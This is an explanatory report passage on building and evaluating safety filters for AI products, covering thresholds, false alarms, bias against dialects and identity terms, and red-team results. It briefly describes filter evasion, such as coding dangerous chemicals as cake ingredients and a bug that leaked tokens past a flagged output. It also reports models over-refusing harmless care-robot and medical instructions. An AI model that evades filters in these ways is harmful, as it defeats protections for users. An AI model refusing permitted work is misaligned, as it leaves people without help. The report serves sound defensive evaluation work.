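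The best length for the policy is less clear. OpenAI's early tests favoured 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue for much longer documents, and their harassment document alone runs to over 300 lines. They had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, the models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the category and the models compared. With the long documents, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The smallest GPT-5.4 model still disagreed about ten times as often as the larger versions, so a long policy may be of little use to a filter that runs on a small model. A provider could label its examples with the long version, then test whether a short one reproduces those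 labels.

### Collecting and labelling examples

The provider needs labelled examples to test any filter, and many more to train one. People often label inconsistently, even with a detailed policy. In Berlin and Swanda's test on 392 conversations, three human annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three language models using the same policy document. For hate speech, which is easier to define, the figures were 23 for the annotators and 14 for the models. The annotators tended to file conversations under a neighbouring category, or to flag death threats with no identifiable target, which the policy excluded.

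Three models may agree on a label because they make the same mistake, so medical labels need a clinician's check. For LingSante MedGuard's benchmark, licensed physicians reviewed 500 random examples in each of three areas and found 98.6% of the medical safety labels correct. Even this low error rate limits what a test can measure. If 1.4% of the "harmless" labels are wrong, a perfect filter will appear to have a false alarm rate of 1.4%, and the provider cannot tell whether its own filter's real rate is 1% or 0.1%. The provider should therefore recheck by hand every case where the filter and the label disagree.

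The choice of examples matters as much as the labels. LingSante MedGuard's developers built 10,000 pairs of examples in which the consultation is the same and only the proposed drug differs. One drug interacts with the patient's medication and the other does not. A filter trained on these pairs cannot succeed by learning which patient descriptions tend to come with a harmful answer.

Harmful outputs are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspicious conversations and 1,000 apparently harmless ones per category, then reweighted the results to match real traffic. In a hypothetical example using the same sample sizes, 2% of a provider's traffic is suspicious, and reviewers find harm in 40 of the 200 suspicious conversations and 1 of the 1,000 others. Harmful conversations make up 41 of the 1,200 in the sample, or 3.4%, but their estimated share of all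 traffic is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%.

Examples should also come from real use where possible. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe the filter for Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body in England. Before launch, they tested the filter on lessons that experts had already rated for sensitive content. They also had Aila generate over 1,000 lessons without a teacher's input, but these were tamer than real ones because teachers steer lessons in directions Aila would not take by itself.

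### Types of filter

The filter that takes the least computation is a list of words or patterns. AWS's product can block exact phrases and search for patterns such as account numbers, and Microsoft offers blocklists. In the triage assistant, a rule that looks for a number followed by "mg" would find most doses almost instantly, but it could not determine whether a dose was right. Such a rule is most useful for deciding which answers need a slower check.

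A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers usually need thousands of examples and that the classifier never receives the policy itself. Developers therefore have to retrain the classifier if the policy changes. But the classifier is fast and cheap to run. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that responds up to 17 times faster than much larger guard models.

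Some language models take the written policy as an input each time they check a text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so the provider can change the policy without retraining the model. It also gives reasons for its verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a fast mode for routine filtering and a reasoning mode for audits. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model that scores content against a question the operator writes, which for the tutor might be "Does this reply contain the full solution?" This flexibility can require a lot of computing. OpenAI has spent up to 16% of the total computing for some recent launches on safety reasoning. It also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

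Other filters check facts or scope. AWS's grounding check scores how well an answer matches a source document, and its automated reasoning check tests the answer against logical rules. Microsoft has a similar groundedness filter, still in preview and off by default. A grounding check would catch a dose that appears nowhere in the hospital's drug guide, but it might miss a correct quotation from a guideline that does not apply to the patient. LingSante MedGuard's developers give the example of an answer that recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL, citing guidance that excludes people above 190. The drug may well have been appropriate, but the cited guidance did not apply to that patient.

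A scope check blocks answers that fall outside the product's purpose, whether or not they are true. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built one for g-AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients. The check screens each reply for individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Detecting such advice is easier than checking whether it is correct, but this approach works only if someone else gives the advice.

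| Type | What the provider prepares | Time and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | Lists of terms and patterns | Almost none |
| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled examples | Often well under a second |
| Language model with a written policy | A policy and a labelled test set | Up to several seconds if it reasons |
| Fact or scope check | Trusted sources, rules or a definition of the product's scope | From one quick comparison to several searches |

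Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a guard model that writes out its reasoning at about 10 seconds per verdict, and a classifier at 68 milliseconds. Checking a million outputs one at a time on a single processor of the kind Na used would take the reasoning model about 117 days and the classifier about 19 hours. OpenAI runs a small classifier first and passes only suspicious content to the reasoning model. At Na's speeds, the two stages would take about 75 hours if the classifier passed on 2% of the million outputs. The classifier must then have a very low miss rate, because the reasoning model never receives the harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

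### Checking the input and the output together

"Yes, take two more now" may be safe advice for a patient who has taken one weak painkiller but dangerous for one who has taken eight. A filter that receives only the answer cannot tell the two cases apart. It needs the patient's question, and often the earlier conversation, where the patient may have mentioned an allergy or a pregnancy.

Context also makes deliberate evasion harder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an "exchange classifier", which evaluates a model's output together with the input that led to it. If a user first tells the model to call each dangerous chemical by the name of a cake ingredient, the resulting recipe looks harmless without that instruction.

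Checking only the input, by contrast, misses harmful replies to harmless requests, such as a wrong dose given in answer to a patient's question about a child's fever. An input filter may also block requests that the model would have handled well, for example when a pupil asks for the full solution and the tutor would have replied with a hint. Berlin and Swanda therefore label harmful intent and harmful content separately over the whole conversation, so that a provider can block the content and only log the intent.

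The extra context takes more computing, and users can exploit it, for example by claiming to be a doctor. Clark and colleagues withheld the teacher's messages and Aila's instructions from Aila's filter so that these could not influence its scores. That choice would be a mistake for the triage assistant, because the right dose depends on the patient. A provider could check each output both with and without the context and stop it if either check flags it, but this would cause more false alarms.

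Filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it have even less context. Aila's filter checks each section of a lesson as it appears. Clark and colleagues found that the title "weapons of mass destruction" could get a lesson blocked, although the finished lesson, on ethical and religious views for pupils aged 15 and 16, might have needed only a warning. Na's classifier, which checks after every sentence, cut off 95% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

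### Why most stopped outputs can be harmless

Lowering a filter's threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. Because harmful outputs are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The table compares two filters that each miss 5% of the harmful outputs.

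| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful outputs let through | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless outputs stopped | 9,990 | 999 |
| Harmful share of what the filter stops | 9% | 49% |
| Review time at two minutes per case | 365 hours | 65 hours |

With m for the miss rate, a for the false alarm rate and h for the share of outputs that are harmful, the harmful share of what the filter stops is:

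h × (1 − m) ÷ (h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × a)

Even if the filter caught every harmful output, this share would still be only 9% at a 1% false alarm rate, because the filter would catch just 50 more harmful outputs while still raising 9,990 false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about email screening, where the false alarm rate largely determines how much work human reviewers have. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in ten cases out of eleven may also start to approve everything.

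### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

The better filter in the table is a separate filter, not the first one with a higher threshold. Raising the first filter's threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more harmful outputs through. If raising it cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and increases the miss rate from 5% to 20%, the provider has 8,991 fewer false alarms and 150 more missed harmful outputs, or about 60 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. The provider should raise the threshold only if one miss is less serious than 60 false alarms.

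For the triage assistant, 60 false alarms might take two hours of nurses' time, at two minutes each, but a missed overdose could kill someone, so the provider should keep the lower threshold. For the tutor, the higher threshold is better, because letting a full solution through spoils one exercise, while 60 false alarms leave 60 pupils without a hint. The same tutor needs a much lower threshold for replies about self-harm, so a provider should set thresholds by category.

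The general rule is to stop an output if its probability of being harmful exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 60 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1.6% probability of harm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%. Both are far below 50%, so the filter should act even when harm is unlikely. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a judgement, and some harms are hard to quantify, but any threshold implies a ratio that the provider should be able to defend.

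A classifier's score is often not a true probability. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the training examples were harmful, and some of the tested training methods raised that share to 20%. Such rebalancing helps a classifier learn but inflates its scores. If a classifier trained on 20% harmful data gives an output a score of 50%, but only 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful in use, the actual probability that the output is harmful is about 0.4%. Some filters give almost no intermediate scores. In Na's tests, 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were practically zero or one, which left no room to adjust the threshold.

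Common ways of choosing a threshold can hide how many false alarms they treat as equal to one miss. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which in effect minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. When 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, this treats one miss as equal to 999 false alarms. That ratio may suit the triage assistant but would be far too high for the tutor's full solutions. The paper also gives a more cautious option, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, but this lets a single odd example determine the threshold.

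Vendors set default thresholds according to their own tests and priorities. By default, Microsoft's filters block content of medium or high severity but not low. Mistral bases its default on an internal test set and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when it updates the model. Clark and colleagues deliberately made Aila's filter oversensitive because some pupils are as young as five. The filter scores lesson content from 1 to 5, where 5 means no concern, and blocks the lesson if any score in a "toxic" category is below 5.

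ConformalGuard sets the threshold from a target false alarm rate. The provider scores a set of harmless outputs kept out of training. For a target of 1%, the filter stops a new output only if it scores higher than 99% of those outputs. This keeps the expected false alarm rate at about 1%, as long as the harmless outputs in use resemble those in the set.

A filter's threshold may produce more false alarms in use than it did in testing. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a filter threshold for AI agents that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. The original sample was also small: even if the tasks had not changed, zero false alarms in 192 replies would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. To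 be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider needs about 3,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

### What happens to a stopped output

The threshold also depends on what the filter does after a detection, because that determines how much harm a false alarm does. AWS and Microsoft both offer the option to record a detection without acting on it, though Microsoft requires approval to do this for its main harm categories. Recording alone is a sensible way to test a threshold on real traffic, provided another safeguard protects users in the meantime.

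Blocking is the simplest action. Under the Department for Education's standards, the pupil should get an immediate explanation in age-appropriate language, and the product should alert a supervisor. Aila ends the teacher's session and alerts Oak's team after a "toxic" result, but for milder concerns it shows the teacher a warning and keeps the lesson. On the triage assistant, blocking can cause harm because a patient with chest pain who receives only "I can't help with that" may delay seeking care. The replacement message should therefore include instructions for reaching a nurse or an emergency service.

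If the harmful part is small, the system can remove or rewrite it. AWS's filter can mask a name or address and let the rest through. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that scores draft answers to patients for two kinds of risk, gives the model feedback and has it try again. If the draft still fails after a set number of attempts, the system sends it to a fallback or a person. LingSante MedGuard marks the faulty sentence, or the place where a warning is missing, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole answer. Every rewritten answer needs a new check, because the model may, for example, correct the dose but drop the advice to see a doctor.

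The third option is to hold the output for a person to review, which suits cases where missing a harmful output and blocking a harmless one would both do serious damage. In g-AMIE, the filter removes individual advice from the conversation, and a physician later reviews the proposed diagnosis and plan, edits them if necessary and authorises the message to the patient. Vedadi and colleagues tested this in 60 simulated scenarios with actors as patients. The delay is acceptable for a routine appointment but not for an emergency. A provider also needs enough reviewers, since at a 1% false alarm rate the filter in the table would send them 10,940 cases per million outputs.

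### Monitoring many decisions

A filter that reads one rejection letter at a time cannot detect that a CV screener rejects one group more often, because a fair screener and a biased one can send identical letters. Changing the filter's policy or threshold does not solve this. Adding the applicant's CV to the filter's input would help only when the CV alone shows that the rejection was wrong.

The provider or the employer can detect the difference with a monitor, a program that records each decision with the applicant's group and keeps a running comparison of the groups. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that, after 1,000 decisions, has accepted two-thirds of one group and one-third of another. A gap that large over so many decisions justifies an alarm.

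Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a provider tests each month's decisions at the 5% significance level, a fair system has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate of bias after every decision. Some have error bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the provider can check as often as it likes, while others have bounds that hold only at a single moment chosen in advance.

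*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) solves the problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the system favours one group. In a simple version, the gambler starts with a stake of 1, and the monitor takes one applicant from each group at a time. It multiplies the stake by:

1 + b × (result for A − result for B)

A result is 1 if the tool shortlists the applicant and 0 if it does not, and b is the fraction of the stake the gambler bets. The monitor raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If both groups have the same selection rate, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With selection rates of 30% and 20% and b at 0.26, the alarm takes about 225 pairs on average. In practice, the provider does not know the best value of b beforehand, so the alarm would usually take longer.

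This version tests for any difference, so with enough applicants it will flag a trivial one. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) instead tests against a tolerance, which better fits the limits in a provider's bias profile.

The employer cannot tell from an alarm who was wrongly rejected or why the rates differ. The monitor also needs data on group membership, whose use is legally restricted. It measures only past decisions, and the applicant pool or the employer's adverts may change next month. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a monitor can measure fairness over a finite run of decisions without assumptions about how the environment behaves, but it needs such assumptions to measure the system's long-run fairness. When the alarm sounds, the employer can suspend automatic rejections for all applicants, have recruiters review recent rejections, and give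 the provider the totals it needs to look for the cause.

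## How well filters catch harm, and whom they wrongly block

A filter's error rates depend partly on the material it checks. The same filter can catch nearly all the harm in one test set and miss half in another. A provider can use published figures to shortlist filters, but not to predict how one will perform in its own system.

### Comparisons of current filters

Filter makers often run their own comparisons with competing filters. *Exstill* (2026) tests two new filters, both called Polyglot-DC, against four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. The larger Polyglot-DC filter came within a point of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B at detecting harm. But it flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

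Few products could tolerate such rates, but the rates are probably lower on ordinary traffic because benchmarks often include harmless prompts that look dangerous. The detection scores are also somewhat inflated. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the comparison counts that label as safe or unsafe, whichever gives the better score on each benchmark, whereas a provider has to choose one reading before release and keep to it.

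Comparing filters at the same false alarm rate is fairer, since a filter that blocks everything misses no harm. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each filter's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items, counts the harmful items it catches, and repeats the test with a limit of 10%. A vendor could truthfully advertise very different catch rates for the same filter, depending on the limit chosen. In *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests filters in specialist fields, a filter called Aegis-Guard-D caught 69% of harmful responses at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 34% at 1%.

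### New material, other languages and long texts

Filters often do worse on prompts that were not in public collections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters' results on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score started lower but fell by only 6.5 points.

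With 145 prompts, the 33.8% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, which is small compared with the 57-point fall. The new prompts were also less obviously harmful, so the fall could be due to their novelty, their difficulty or both. Either way, a provider that picks the filter with the best public score may pick the wrong one. It should keep a private test set drawn from its own product.

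Safety measures also tend to work less well outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists several benchmarks that show this, including one with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. In a test exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgements, safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the gap varied with the type of harm. Both works mainly concern models' own safety training, but a separate filter built on a language model could easily have the same weakness.

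An average over several languages can hide poor results in one of them. *Exstill*'s comparison covers five of the European Union's 24 official languages; 45% of its items are in English, and the Portuguese results come from two benchmarks. A provider that sells a benefits assistant in Finland needs a test in Finnish, preferably with texts that Finnish speakers wrote, because translated prompts may not contain the insults or euphemisms that people there use.

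Filters trained on short texts also detect harm less well in long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) places a harmful passage inside harmless text and varies the total length from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. One version repeats the harmful passage as the text grows, to test whether filters fail because the text is long or because the harmful share is small. The paper's simplest remedy, splitting the text into chunks and checking each one, restores much of the lost detection.

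Chunking takes more computing, and each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 15% of harmless documents that have 32 chunks. A triage assistant that checks a whole conversation in chunks may therefore need a higher threshold for flagging each chunk than one that checks single answers.

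### Medical filters

In medicine, the same kind of filter can look excellent or poor depending on the harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested small versions of Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on medical queries, and both blocked over 98% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical queries, or 6.4%, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

A model should refuse these requests, which are often recognisable from their wording. Detecting a wrong dose in a well-meant answer is a different task, and general guard models did poorly at it in the LingSante MedGuard tests. A hospital can therefore infer almost nothing about dosing errors from a product page that claims the filter "blocks 98% of harmful medical queries".

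### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a filter in daily use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the model's answers. A language model generated training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and a pool of harmless queries. The output classifier updates its harm score with each token and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold.

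Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a prototype filter, for prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more selective version. In automated tests, that version cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power.

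In the trial of the prototype, an ordinary software error also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. The error was in the system around the classifier, which is a reason to test the whole installation rather than the filter alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the successor, which screens every exchange with a check on the model's activations that takes very little compute. This check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The paper compares four designs. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden questions.

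| Design | Live queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28 | 8.8 |
| Activation check, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The final design clearly reduces the extra computing needed, which Anthropic puts at about 1%. Whether it also improves safety is less certain, because the last figure in the table comes from one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and chance could explain its difference from the other rows.

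Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the other designs refused even fewer queries.

The 0.05% comes from a trial on a month of live traffic from December 2025, and it counts all the queries the system would have refused, harmful or not. There were therefore at most 500 false alarms per million queries. Live traffic gives no comparable figure for misses, since nobody labels what gets through. Determined users can sometimes defeat even strong filters.

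None of these figures applies to a hiring or benefits tool. The classifiers target "a narrow category of harmful content", which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most people never write anything close to that subject, so false alarms are much easier to keep rare. In a benefits assistant, nearly every letter mentions income, illness or family, and a harmful letter may differ from a harmless one by a single wrong fact.

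The average refusal rate also doesn't show how often filters block people whose work is near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the activation check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could therefore be refused much more often than the average suggests.

### Wrongful blocking as a harm

A false alarm takes the provider some time to review, but it can do much more harm to the person concerned. If a filter holds back a letter approving a benefit, the claimant has to wait for the money.

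Such errors become discriminatory when they fall mainly on one group. Suppose the model in a benefits assistant writes equally good letters to everyone, but its filter wrongly stops 1% of letters in general and 4% of those that mention a same-sex partner. The claimants with same-sex partners then face a delay four times as often. A filter can learn this bias without anyone intending it, from training texts in which words for gay people often appeared next to insults.

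Under EU law, a filter that applies the same threshold to everyone but blocks one group more often could count as indirect discrimination, unless the provider can justify it.

### The "Lost in Moderation" audit

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services that companies use to detect hate speech. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024, using four sets of texts that people had labelled as hateful or not. The table gives the results for three of these sets: Civil Comments (50,000 long comments with explicit hate), HateXplain (14,000 short texts with explicit hate) and SBIC (33,000 texts in which the hate is often implied). Each cell shows the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

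| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% |

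Google's main service missed very little explicit hate, but only because it flagged most of the harmless texts too. OpenAI's missed 9% of the hateful texts in one set and 53% in another. A provider that had tested it only on explicit insults would have greatly underestimated how many implied ones it missed.

Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than from how the filter scores texts. On the fourth set, ToxiGen, Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it ranked the texts fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts.

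False alarms were also more common for some groups than for others. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only half were hateful. The services in the audit tended to flag harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people too often. They also missed much implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people. A service can therefore block a group's ordinary speech while letting through abuse against that group.

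To check whether identity words were partly responsible, Hartmann and colleagues ran a matched-pair test. They changed only the group named in a sentence, for instance from a minority to the corresponding majority, and compared the scores. Naming LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score with every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, and the label "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. The effect does not apply to every minority, since terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than the word "white".

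The researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses, using software to estimate how much each word had contributed to the result. Words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless texts over the threshold, while "lucky" and "health" made hateful texts look safe. The services often flagged people arguing against hate because those people used the same words as the people they were answering.

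In their reading, the researchers also found errors in the test sets. They judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms, depending on the service, to be hateful. The actual false alarm rates are therefore somewhat lower than those in the table, but still high.

The audit found that large vendors sold filters with a well-known bias years after researchers first described it, so a provider cannot assume that a commercial filter is free of it. However, the audit covered social media posts, so its figures don't measure how often a filter would block letters about benefits, which are politer and more uniform. The services may also have changed since 2024.

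### Dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early research. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

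Language models still tend to rate texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models did so, though the average difference was only 0.09 points. The difference was 0.77 points for how professional the text sounded, and all 19 models rated the writers as less hireable. A filter that flags an "unprofessional tone" in job applications would therefore be riskier for these writers than one that flags threats.

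A difference in toxicity scores changes a filter's decision only when the blocking threshold falls between the scores. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average. If two texts scored 0.18 and 0.10, for example, a threshold of 0.5 would block neither, while a threshold of 0.15 would block only the text in African American English. The company that sets the threshold therefore partly decides whether the bias causes harm.

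*Not Safe for All* (2026) measured how often safeguards on image generators block harmless prompts in five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same requests in standard American English. Another safeguard, PromptGuard, censored 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 20% in standard English.

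The researchers also added spelling mistakes to standard prompts, changing them about as much as the dialects do, and concluded that unusual spelling alone did not explain the gap. Some safeguards showed almost no gap for Indian English, so a result for one dialect does not reliably predict the result for another.

### Reclaimed slurs and mentions of identity

Some groups reclaim slurs by using them among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and filters, along with Perspective API, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five people from the group concerned had labelled each post, and about 59% used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

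The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak. It was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers built it for chatbot conversations rather than posts, which made this test hard for it. The annotators also judged each post as if its author belonged to the group, and a filter usually cannot determine this from the text.

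Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. The change reduced false alarms but increased misses. The researchers' set-up offered no comparable way to change the policy for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, so a customer that found the same fault in either filter would have to retrain or replace it.

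Even people who recognise a friendly use of a slur may not want to read it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which collected the posts, therefore asked annotators separately whether a filter should report each one, first assuming that its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming otherwise. Slurs are rare in benefits letters, but school tutoring and triage systems receive messages from people who use them, sometimes about themselves.

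Filters can also be more likely to flag text merely because it mentions a group. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from ordinary web pages.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
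| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high because the researchers used only sentences that at least one older filter, such as a list of sexual words, had already flagged. The sentences about each group also differed in content. If web pages that mention women contain more pornography, an unbiased filter would flag sentences about women more often. The table therefore shows unequal flagging, but not how much of it was wrong.

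Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept in the training data 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This figure is not a false alarm rate either, because the sample contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove a text from training data, not whether a chatbot should show it to someone. The students also agreed only moderately with each other.

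### Testing false alarms by group

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by testing on its own product's outputs. It needs harmless outputs for each group at risk, and labellers should not see the filter's result before they label them. Where an output's meaning depends on dialect or community, some labellers should come from that group.

In a hypothetical example, a provider tests a filter on 3,000 harmless letters that mention a disability and 3,000 that don't. The filter stops 75 of the first group and 30 of the second, so the false alarm rates are 2.5% and 1%. The provider should compare these two rates. If it instead compares the shares that got through, 97.5% and 99%, the ratio is 0.98, which would pass a four-fifths test even though disabled claimants are wrongly stopped at two and a half times the rate of others.

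Because false alarms are rare, the test needs large samples. By the approximation used earlier for selection rates, a provider needs about 2,300 harmless outputs per group to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 2%, but only about 280 to distinguish 1% from 5%. With 50 letters per group, a provider could miss even a serious gap.

Testing with matched pairs takes fewer cases. The provider takes a letter to a woman that says "you live with your husband", changes "husband" to "wife", and checks whether the filter's decision changes. It can also compare a standard sentence with its equivalent in a dialect, if a speaker confirms that the meaning is the same. As with CVs, the provider still has to compare real letters, because one group's letters may, for instance, list more medical terms.

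The provider should also measure what share of harmful outputs the filter misses for each group. Otherwise it could close the gap in false alarms by weakening the protection for one group. If staff review the blocked letters, the provider should record how long people in each group wait, since a quick review may undo most of the harm of being blocked, while a long wait may add to it.

When a test reveals a gap between groups, the right remedy depends on the cause. Some filters can indicate which passage led to their verdict, and *TRACE* (2026) tests guard models on this ability as well as on the verdict. If the passage is just the word "wife", the provider can add harmless examples with that word to the training data, or write an explicit exception into the policy, and then repeat both tests. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false alarms but might leave the ratio between the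 groups unchanged.

### Excessive refusal in health and education

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which affects the user in the same way as a filter wrongly blocking them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the instructions. A care robot that refused about one in eight proper instructions would be of little use on a ward, although the paper calls such refusals rare.

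Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Forty-four of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.9%, more than other Claude models. The safest models generally did not refuse more harmless instructions than the others, so a model can be safe without refusing excessively.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions have become very rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, or about 16, of which 14 were in Swahili and Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The study counted only outright refusals, so these figures exclude answers that were too vague to help.

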